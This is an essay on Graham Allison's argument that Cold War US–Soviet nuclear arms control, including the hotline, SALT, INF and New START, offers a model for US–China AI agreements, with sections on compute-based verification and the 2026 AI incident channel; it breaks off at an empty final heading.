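# Graham Allison's use of nuclear arms control history as a model for AI

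## Allison's work and the nuclear history he relies on

Graham Allison is an American political scientist at Harvard who has spent half a century studying how governments make decisions about nuclear weapons and war. Since 2023 he has argued that the United States and China should use the nuclear history of the Cold War as a guide to artificial intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union were deadly rivals racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and they still agreed to limits that served them both. Allison thinks the United States and China can agree on similar limits for AI.

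Allison first argued for using nuclear history as a guide to AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), written with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and published weeks before Kissinger died. They called the lessons of the nuclear era "the best guidance available" for leaders confronting AI. A year later, Allison wrote *The National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024) alone for the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum of former officials and business leaders. He judged the differences between AI and nuclear weapons to be more important than the similarities, whereas he and Kissinger had called the differences "at least as significant". Both papers use the same account of nuclear history.

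Allison made his name with *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The book explains the same events in three ways: as the choices of rational states, as the output of large organizations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. It has sold more than 500,000 copies. He was later founding dean of Harvard's Kennedy School, an adviser to Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense and an assistant secretary of defense under Bill Clinton. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) he argued that terrorists could get a nuclear bomb, and that governments could stop them by securing weapons and the material to make them. The AI essays return to this worry and list keeping dangerous technology away from rogue groups on either side as one of the interests that rivals share.

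*Destined for War* (2017) supplied the other half of the argument, the rivalry with China. Allison took from the Greek historian Thucydides the idea that a fast-rising power and the ruling power it threatens to displace tend to go to war, often without either wanting it. He calls this the Thucydides Trap. His team at Harvard found 16 such rivalries in the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war. Xi Jinping raised the idea in conversation with Donald Trump, according to *Applied History* (2026), a reading brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, which Allison directed until 2017.

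### Applied history

In the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson define applied history as "the explicit attempt to illuminate current challenges and choices by analyzing historical precedents". An applied historian starts from a decision someone has to make now, rather than from a past event to be explained, and searches the record for similar cases, for clues about what may happen and for policies worth trying. In 2016 the two men founded a project at Harvard to promote the practice, and they wanted the White House to have a council of historical advisers alongside its economic one.

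Allison tests historical analogies with a procedure from the Harvard historian Ernest May. The user writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draws a line down the middle, and labels one column "similar" and the other "different". Under the procedure, anyone who cannot list at least three points in each column should consult a historian. Allison applied it to the comparison between today's US–China rivalry and Europe in 1914. He found seven similarities and seven differences, and concluded that war was more likely than he had previously thought, "but still unlikely".

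May's sheet of paper is a fairly weak guard against lazy comparisons. It makes a writer look for differences but gives no rule for weighing them, and a single difference can invalidate an analogy despite a dozen similarities. Allison and Ferguson leave the weighing to judgment. They quote Kissinger's remark that history is not a cookbook of tested recipes, which also appears in the essay on AI.

### The arms race and the Cuban Missile Crisis

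In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Its proposal to place all such weapons under an international authority, the Baruch Plan, failed at the United Nations in 1946, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own. Both countries then built hydrogen bombs, with yields in millions of tons of TNT instead of thousands, and missiles that could cross the planet in 30 minutes. Kissinger and Allison put the two arsenals at more than 60,000 weapons at their height. (Writing alone, Allison gives more than 50,000 for each side, which would make over 100,000. The joint figure is the sounder one.)

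American strategists responded with the idea of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with harm far greater than any possible gain. The threat has to be credible, and the weapons needed to carry it out have to survive a first strike. Planners therefore spread their weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, reasoning that no surprise attack could destroy all three. When both sides have forces that can survive an attack and strike back, neither can attack without being destroyed in return. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Neither government chose it, and each tried to escape it, failed, and had to look for ways to compete short of all-out war.

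In October 1962 John F. Kennedy confronted the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, over nuclear missiles that Moscow had placed in Cuba. The United States still had far more nuclear weapons, but according to Kissinger and Allison, US intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans, about a third of the population. In his solo paper, Allison adds that Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Kennedy's estimate was an impression rather than a calculation, and it comes from his aide Theodore Sorensen, who recalled the remark in a biography three years later. The two leaders agreed that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba, while Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

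Allison argues that fear gave both governments a self-interested reason for restraint. If winning the first exchange could still mean 62 million deaths, superiority no longer made a country safe. Each government then had a stake in preventing mistakes on the other side, because a misread signal or an unauthorized launch in Moscow could destroy Washington. More nuclear states would also mean more crises like the one over Cuba. In *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*, Xu (2026) reported that Allison, at Davos in January 2026, traced the whole nonproliferation regime, the rules and institutions that keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states, to the two countries' "brush with nuclear Armageddon" over Cuba.

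The dates support Allison's account best in the case of the hotline. The United States proposed a direct emergency link on December 12, 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union accepted on April 5, 1963, according to the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy foundation. The two countries signed the agreement on June 20, ten days after Kennedy's speech on peace at American University. The link was a teletype circuit to the Pentagon, not the red telephone of popular imagination. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that written messages allowed time to read and reply with care, while a call would have depended on rapid translation. The link cut the time for an exchange between leaders from hours to minutes. The Stanley Center counts this as the first arms control agreement between the two countries, but it limited no weapons and is better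 described as a "confidence-building measure", a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding.

The test ban fits less neatly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on August 5, 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* dates the start of negotiations to May 1955 and stresses public alarm over radioactive fallout. The crisis may therefore have helped to finish the treaty, but it did not prompt the negotiations. The first limits on the missiles themselves took another nine years, and the Soviet arsenal grew throughout.

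### What the treaties limited, and which survive

Allison uses "arms control" to mean any limit that rivals agree to place on weapons or their use, whether they sign it or merely observe it. One of the earliest was a tacit agreement between the superpowers not to interfere with each other's surveillance. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, has catalogued the long series of formal agreements.

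| Agreement | Signed | What it did | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum | June 1963 | Set up a direct teletype link; no limit on weapons | Still in place, with later upgrades |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force |
| Nonproliferation Treaty | 1968 | Barred the spread of nuclear weapons to more states | In force |
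| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | Froze missile silos (1,054 US, 1,618 Soviet) and capped submarine launch tubes | Expired 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | May 1972 | Limited each side to 200 missile interceptors, later 100 | Ended after US withdrawal, 2002 |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Would have capped missile launchers and bombers at 2,250 each | Never entered into force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended after US withdrawal, 2019 |
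| START I | July 1991 | Capped each side at 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired 2009 |
| New START | April 2010 | Capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Expired February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty is the strangest item on the list because it restricted *defenses*. Its logic comes from MAD. A country with good missile defenses might think it could strike first and intercept whatever missiles its rival had left to fire back. The rival, fearing this, would want to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis before losing them. Strategists call that pressure to shoot first "crisis instability," and the treaty was meant to reduce it by leaving both populations exposed.

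The agreements also became more ambitious over time. SALT I limited silos and launch tubes but not bombers or warheads, so each side could go on adding warheads to the missiles it had. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of weapon, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The warhead ceiling fell by 74 percent between START I and New START. Even SALT II, which never became law, had some effect. Jimmy Carter shelved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments promised to keep to its terms, and the promise held until Reagan dropped it in 1986.

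Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the sides talked. By late September 2026 negotiations had still not begun, and DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, noted that no nuclear arms control treaty between the two powers remained in effect. The test ban and the Nonproliferation Treaty, which many other countries have joined, survive.

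On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Reagan made famous. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

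Kissinger and Allison cite most of these treaties as proof that enemies can restrain themselves, but they leave out how the treaties ended. By the time their essay appeared in October 2023, the ABM Treaty had been over for 21 years and the INF Treaty for four, and Russia had suspended New START. They also list SALT II without mentioning that it never took effect. The history Allison offers as a model therefore includes the collapse of nearly everything the two superpowers negotiated between themselves, although the agreements may have worked while they lasted. He has since come closer to acknowledging this. At a Harvard panel in April 2026, he worried that SALT, START and New START would come to look like "relics of the past", according to Russia Matters' *Belfer Center's Inaugural Carnesale Convenings Probe the Future of Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2026).

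### "80, 80 and 9"

Allison sums up the results of this history in three numbers. In 2024 they were 78, 78 and 9, and in his interview with Mecklin (2025), *Harvard's Graham Allison on the second Trump administration*, they were 80, 80 and 9. By then the world had gone 80 years without a war between great powers, which Allison calls the longest such stretch since the Roman Empire, and 80 years without anyone using a nuclear weapon in war. Only nine states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) had nuclear weapons, out of some 90 that he thinks could build them.

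The count of peaceful years holds only if China was not yet a great power when its troops fought American troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The count of nine nuclear states is firmer, and Allison thinks it the most remarkable of the three numbers. He often compares it with Kennedy's forecast, which he usually gives as 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s. Kennedy actually said "15 or 20 or 25" in March 1963, as Allison correctly quoted at the April panel, which is still well above nine.

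Allison insists that none of this is natural or secure. He tells students to picture a dam holding back events that would otherwise have happened. In the 2024 paper he judged that neither the peace between great powers nor the record of nuclear non-use was likely to last another generation. He pointed to Russia's threats to use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine and says the CIA put the odds of a strike at 50-50, though in the New York Times report he cites, those odds applied only if Ukrainian forces broke through and threatened Crimea. In April 2026 he bet that the number of nuclear states would not still be nine at the end of the next decade. Doubts about American protection had grown, and other governments had seen from the US–Israeli campaign against Iran what can happen to a country without the bomb. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard colleague on the same panel, took the other side of the bet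 because building a usable arsenal is slow and dangerous.

Allison gives most of the credit for the nuclear record to American statecraft under presidents of both parties. Historians of the Cuban missile crisis give luck a larger role. In *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), Martin Sherwin describes a Soviet submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface on October 27, 1962. Its captain wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy and Khrushchev had no part in that decision. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, wrote in 1969 that its happy ending was "plain dumb luck". Neither Sherwin nor Acheson was discussing Allison's use of the crisis as a model for AI.

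Allison accepts some of this. The 2024 paper credits "grace and good fortune" alongside wise policy, and *Essence of Decision* is full of organizations doing things their leaders did not intend. But he never says how much luck there was, and his own figures suggest there was a good deal. If Kennedy's odds were right, the chance of getting through one such crisis was between a half and two thirds, and the chance of getting through three would be between one in eight and three in ten. The danger of the Cuban crisis helps Allison explain why both governments wanted restraint afterward, but it also makes their survival weaker evidence that they managed the danger well.

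Allison's case is stronger when it rests on particular episodes than on the 80-year record. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Washington and Moscow used the hotline almost two dozen times, partly to explain American fleet movements in the Mediterranean that the Soviets might have mistaken for an attack. Five years earlier, before the hotline existed, each reply would have taken hours.

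## From US–Soviet restraint to US–China talks on AI

Allison argues from the Cold War to AI in five steps. Most come from *The Path to AI Arms Control*, his 2023 essay with Kissinger. The ranking in the second step comes from a paper he wrote alone in 2024.

1. The United States and the Soviet Union were deadly enemies, and they still found interests they shared.
2. One was keeping the bomb from other countries. Each superpower would have liked to be the only one with nuclear weapons. Failing that it preferred two nuclear powers, and failing that a small club.
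3. Another was firm control. Each wanted the other's weapons secure against theft, accident and unauthorized launch.
4. The United States and China now hold a similar position in AI, because only they have the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models.
5. This will not last, and both countries will soon build AI into their defenses, so they should talk now.

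The argument rests mainly on how the two countries rank the outcomes. Their preferences differ only at the top, where each wants the monopoly for itself. Once neither can have a monopoly, both governments want the number of nuclear powers to stop growing, and they can work for that together without trusting each other. This reasoning assumes that both sides have given up on their first choice, and it is not obvious that Washington or Beijing has done so with AI.

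Nuclear history is also a better precedent for a small club of powers than for a duopoly. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, and France and China had followed by the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1968. The superpowers had missed the chance to agree on how to stop the spread while they were the only two countries with the bomb.

Allison's best example of the third step is the permissive action link, an electronic lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from working until someone enters the right code. The United States developed these locks to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches. It then had an interest in the Soviet Union building similar locks, since a rogue Soviet officer with a working missile also threatened the United States. According to Kissinger and Allison, the two sides found it worthwhile to describe their safeguards to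 each other.

The equivalent for AI would be sharing methods for keeping powerful models under control. Governments may be less willing to share these than locks for nuclear weapons, which don't make a bomb more powerful. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product and a better weapon.

### The proposals they reject

Kissinger and Allison think the boldest proposals for AI repeat ideas that failed in the 1940s. At the end of the Second World War, Henry Stimson, Harry Truman's secretary of war, suggested that the United States share its atomic monopoly with Stalin's Soviet Union and Churchill's Britain. The three powers would form a "condominium", or joint authority, and keep the bomb from everyone else. Allison returned to this example in 2024 because Stimson was one of the toughest statesmen of his time. If even Stimson proposed giving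 Stalin a share in the bomb, Allison reasons, it is understandable that people feel confused about AI today.

Truman had a committee under Dean Acheson turn the idea into a plan, and the committee went further than Stimson. Under its plan, a UN "atomic development authority" would become the only owner of atomic weapons. The United States would hand over its bombs and its secrets, and no country could develop atomic weapons or build plants to make the material for them. The financier Bernard Baruch took this proposal to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it.

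Kissinger and Allison conclude from this failure that no great power has ever declined to develop a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France built their own bombs, although the United States had promised to protect them. Kissinger and Allison therefore dismiss three proposals for AI: Elon Musk's six-month pause in development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global body to control it. They argue that each would require the leading states to subordinate their sovereignty.

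The Kissinger–Allison rule is a strong argument against abolition, a fairly strong one against a world authority, and a weaker one against a pause. SALT I was itself a freeze on missile silos, and neither superpower gave up its sovereignty to sign it. The rule would count against a pause by one country alone, but a pause that both countries agreed to would closely resemble the treaties Kissinger and Allison admire.

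Apart from concerns about sovereignty, the Baruch Plan may also have failed because it favored the country that was ahead. The United States would have kept its bombs until the authority was working, while the Soviet Union, which was behind, would have had to accept inspection and give up its own program. A country that is behind has good reason to refuse a deal that would keep it there. China might see a freeze on AI the same way if the United States were ahead when it began.

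Kissinger and Allison call for an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organization that inspects civilian nuclear plants. This is mostly consistent with the history above, because the IAEA owns no weapons, whereas Baruch's authority would have owned them. The IAEA's main job is to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them. The great powers could accept it because it required little of them and left the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals alone.

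An AI agency on that pattern would monitor everyone except the two countries with the most advanced models. It would also need a bargain like the one in the Nonproliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear states promised to work toward disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology, and the other members agreed in return not to acquire nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison do not say what the United States and China would offer in exchange for restraint on AI, or how their agency would differ from the global body that Marcus wanted.

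### The proposals they make

The essay's most urgent proposal was that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet in person, perhaps right after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Each should tell the other how he judged the risks of AI, what his government was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting those risks. The two leaders would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, modelled on Track II talks, in which experts from rival countries meet without formally representing their governments. Formal negotiations would come later, beginning with the countries that have advanced AI programs.

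Kissinger and Allison wanted the US president and Congress to set up a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. The commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed to train models such as GPT-4. Companies would also have to stress-test each new model for extreme risks before releasing it. Kissinger and Allison thought every company able to train such models should have a group studying the human and geopolitical consequences of its work.

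None of these proposals limits what either country may build. Although the essay's title refers to arms control, the two men propose conversations, studies and domestic rules. They leave the limits to a later negotiation and do not describe what it would cover. They make a good case for talking about AI arms control, but they do not argue for any particular agreement.

### Allison's revision in 2024

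By October 2024 Allison had grown more doubtful about the comparison, though he still thought the United States and China should explore arms control. He now wrote that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were "more salient than the similarities". He also put more emphasis on uncertainty, concluding after a week of discussions with former officials and technology leaders that no one knew how likely the worst AI risks were or what to do about them.

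Allison reported that the American national security community almost unanimously believed the United States must remain the leader in AI, and he assumed that Xi wanted the same for China. Many strategists told him that discussing the risks with Beijing was pointless. He replied that Washington and Moscow had also each done everything possible to get ahead, yet had still negotiated rules for their competition.

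The bigger change concerns domestic regulation. The 2023 essay called for mandatory safeguards on American companies. A year later Allison predicted that, short of a major catastrophe, the US government would have no more success limiting AI over the next decade than it had had limiting social media. If he is right, an American president can make promises to Beijing about the US armed forces far more easily than about private AI companies.

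### Distraction, vulnerability and speed

Some critics think the nuclear comparison distracts from what is new about AI. Eoin McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports two versions of this complaint in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), which discusses the comparison in general and not Allison's use of it. One is that lessons from an unrelated field get in the way of the new frameworks that AI needs. The other is that talk of annihilation hides more realistic dangers, such as the failure of an AI system that runs national infrastructure, which would be serious without threatening human existence.

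Unlike these critics, McNamara thinks a wider look at nuclear history yields useful ideas as well as irrelevant ones. One is Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, a Cold War concept in which one power voluntarily takes the first step and keeps trying to persuade the others to match it. He suggests the European Union is the power most likely to go first with AI, because it is behind in the race and cares less about military advantage than the United States, China and Russia do. Allison's two-power account has no role for such a third party.

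The importance of the distraction complaint depends on what a government borrows from nuclear arms control. Two rivals can set up an emergency line without believing that AI resembles a nuclear weapon. An AI version of the Nonproliferation Treaty depends on a much closer resemblance between the two, because it assumes that governments can identify the dangerous technology and keep control of it. McNamara notes that AI touches all of society, so countries would struggle even to agree on which dangers to prioritize.

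A deeper problem is that nuclear restraint grew out of fear, while leaders talk about AI as a race that someone can win. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the security scholar Erica Lonergan (2026) quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" and points to China's latest five-year plan, which gives AI a central place and calls for the country to take the "commanding heights" of science and technology. McNamara adds that Vladimir Putin has predicted that the power leading in AI will dominate the global order. Under MAD, by contrast, neither side could win. Allison's ranking applies only to countries that have settled for second best, and a leader who believes victory is possible has no reason to do so.

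Kissinger and Allison partly answer this by pointing out that the superpowers found shared interests even before MAD, while each was still doing everything it could to achieve superiority. The hotline and the test ban support their point, since both came in 1963, when the United States was far ahead. But neither agreement required the United States to give up its lead. The superpowers limited the missiles themselves only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had built up its forces and both governments had accepted that they could not escape MAD. If AI follows the same course, the United States and China can expect agreements on communication and safety now, and limits on capability only once both conclude that being ahead will not protect them.

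Kennedy's government was ahead in 1962 but still frightened, because it had an estimate of how many Americans Soviet retaliation might kill. Allison's 2024 paper says no such estimate is possible for AI, since no one knows how likely the risks are. Kissinger and Allison worry that individuals or small groups could use AI to make deadly viruses, which could threaten both the US and China, whichever was ahead. That threat might one day push the leading country toward restraint, as Soviet missiles did in 1962. So far, though, experts disagree about the danger, and governments rarely give up an advantage because of a disputed risk.

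Allison concedes the objection about speed. He and Kissinger wrote that AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations, and that restraints had to be in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years, by 2028. The Nonproliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and the first limits on missiles followed in 1972. Yet in the same essay Kissinger and Allison recommend formal negotiations and a new international agency, the slowest parts of nuclear arms control, and do not explain how to get them in time.

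The US–Soviet hotline is the best reply to the worry that agreements take too long to reach. The two governments agreed on it within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis. They could agree quickly because it placed no limits on either side, so neither had to calculate what it was giving up.

### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi did meet in California in November 2023, a month after the essay appeared. They agreed to more government dialogue on AI, an outcome that McNamara called "nebulous". A year later they were more definite, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

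In September 2026 Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later. On September 26 both governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House version of the announcement calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and the Chinese version includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control".

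The AI channel was announced about a week after the proposal in New York, a shorter gap than for the hotline. But the hotline agreement provided for a teletype circuit between two capitals and had a clear purpose, while the AI channel still had no defined purpose. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

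Chinese negotiators seem to have seen the same gap. A person on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific issues in November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed what they needed to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report and how soon, and what happens if it fails to report one. Agreeing on the last item would oblige each country to report incidents, rather than just give it a phone line for doing so.

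The talks are also unusual because they take place through trade channels. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the September discussion as the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. The leading American official is the Treasury secretary, whereas the 1963 hotline ran to the Pentagon. Trade officials may be well placed to discuss companies and chips, but they do not command the military forces whose mistakes worried Kennedy and Khrushchev.

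Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel do not amount to arms control, because they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, meant to make the two rivals more transparent to each other. She is writing about the 2026 agreement, not Allison's essays, but her distinction applies to his argument. The US and China have so far agreed to a counterpart of the US–Soviet hotline but not of the arms control treaties.

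That resemblance does not show that Allison influenced the agreement. Any official looking for a precedent would have thought of the hotline, and Allison's January 2026 remark about hotlines concerned US–China relations in general.

On November 10, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be the closest parallel yet to the permissive action link, because each country would be helping the other keep its technology under control. Trump and Xi discussed AI on November 19, but it is unclear whether their officials also held the separate session due that month.

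It is also unclear what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control or suppress AI.

Bessent gave a firmer account on his return, counting an agreement on human involvement in military decisions among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement goes beyond Lonergan's category and beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. A promise to keep humans in military decisions limits how a country may use AI, and Allison counts limits on use as arms control even without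 a signed agreement. That does not settle whether either side could check the other's compliance.

The scope of the promise is uncertain, however, because Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Under the second version, a drone could choose its own targets as long as a person had approved the operation.

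## Verification: counting missiles and checking AI development

A limit on AI is of little use to a country that cannot check whether its rival is keeping it. Kissinger and Allison recognised this problem in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, writing that nuclear weapons could be counted because they were physical objects, and that "where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing, constraints emerged". AI, whose essence they called "conceptual", advances in people's minds and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly observe its use. They still wanted an agency modelled on the IAEA, but did not explain how its inspectors would monitor AI development.

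### How Washington and Moscow checked each other

Until the late 1980s the superpowers watched each other mostly from a distance. American spy satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in 1960, and under SALT I both governments promised not to interfere with this surveillance or hide weapons from it. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could see them. A missile silo takes months to dig, and each navy built its missile submarines in a few known shipyards. The agreement did not limit warheads because they sit out of sight in the nose of a missile.

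Governments also dropped limits they could not check. In early 1963 Washington and Moscow were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two governments signed that August did not ban underground tests.

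The INF Treaty of 1987 brought American inspectors onto Soviet missile bases. The two governments exchanged lists of the missiles the treaty covered and their locations, and inspectors checked the lists and watched the other side destroy the missiles. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Up to 30 inspectors also permanently monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country.

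The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked so alike from the outside that telling them apart required a new instrument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this instrument, a radiation detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons coming from their warheads.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two countries exchanged data on their forces twice a year, gave every missile and bomber its own identification number, and sent each other more than 25,000 notices of movements and other changes. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which the hosts covered to protect the design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed.

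This record mostly supports the rule that arms limits depend on what governments can check. But politics as well as instruments determined what they could check. Moscow resisted intrusive inspection for decades and accepted it for its missiles only under Mikhail Gorbachev, 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis.

### What inspectors could count

The description of AI as conceptual fits algorithms but not the machines that run them. Kissinger and Allison themselves wanted Washington to keep track of the computing capacity behind large models, and that capacity consists of chips that sit in buildings and use electricity.

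New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An agency could register each chip as it left the factory.

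Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centers, based on public sources, located only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. Smaller ones look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined government could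 hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Many proposals would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The calculation is simple:

*training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds*

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If training uses 40 percent of their capacity, 10,000 such chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, while 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can therefore put an upper bound on the training compute without seeing any code.

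### Why a fixed limit would loosen

Better algorithms do more with the same chips. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now, which cuts the time needed on 10,000 chips from 289 days to 48. A developer could also take the full 289 days and use only about 1,700 chips, in a building too small for satellites to pick out reliably. A fixed ceiling on compute would therefore become about six times looser every year, whereas New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads was about as restrictive in its last year as in its first.

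In December 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit at that level would not have covered them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned of this gap and said the company had favored a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

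In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and that the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov's second point seems right. If an agreement aimed to slow the most advanced models, inspectors could concentrate on the largest clusters, which are also the easiest to see. Keeping a particular ability out of reach, such as designing a virus, would require lowering the compute limit every year and inspecting ever smaller sites.

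The published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would cover that thousandfold range in less than four years. The lowest threshold comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. Their plan would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, so it would have to track chips rather than look for buildings.

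A cap on compute could also shift the competition, as SALT I's cap on launchers did. Companies and governments would have more reason to work on algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph.

One alternative is to measure the models rather than the chips. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan replied that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that three Claude Sonnet models had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic prefers to combine several tests of what models can do, with independent evaluators working inside the companies. Such tests come closer to measuring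 danger than a chip count does, but a rival government would need far more access to confirm the results.

### Six layers of checking

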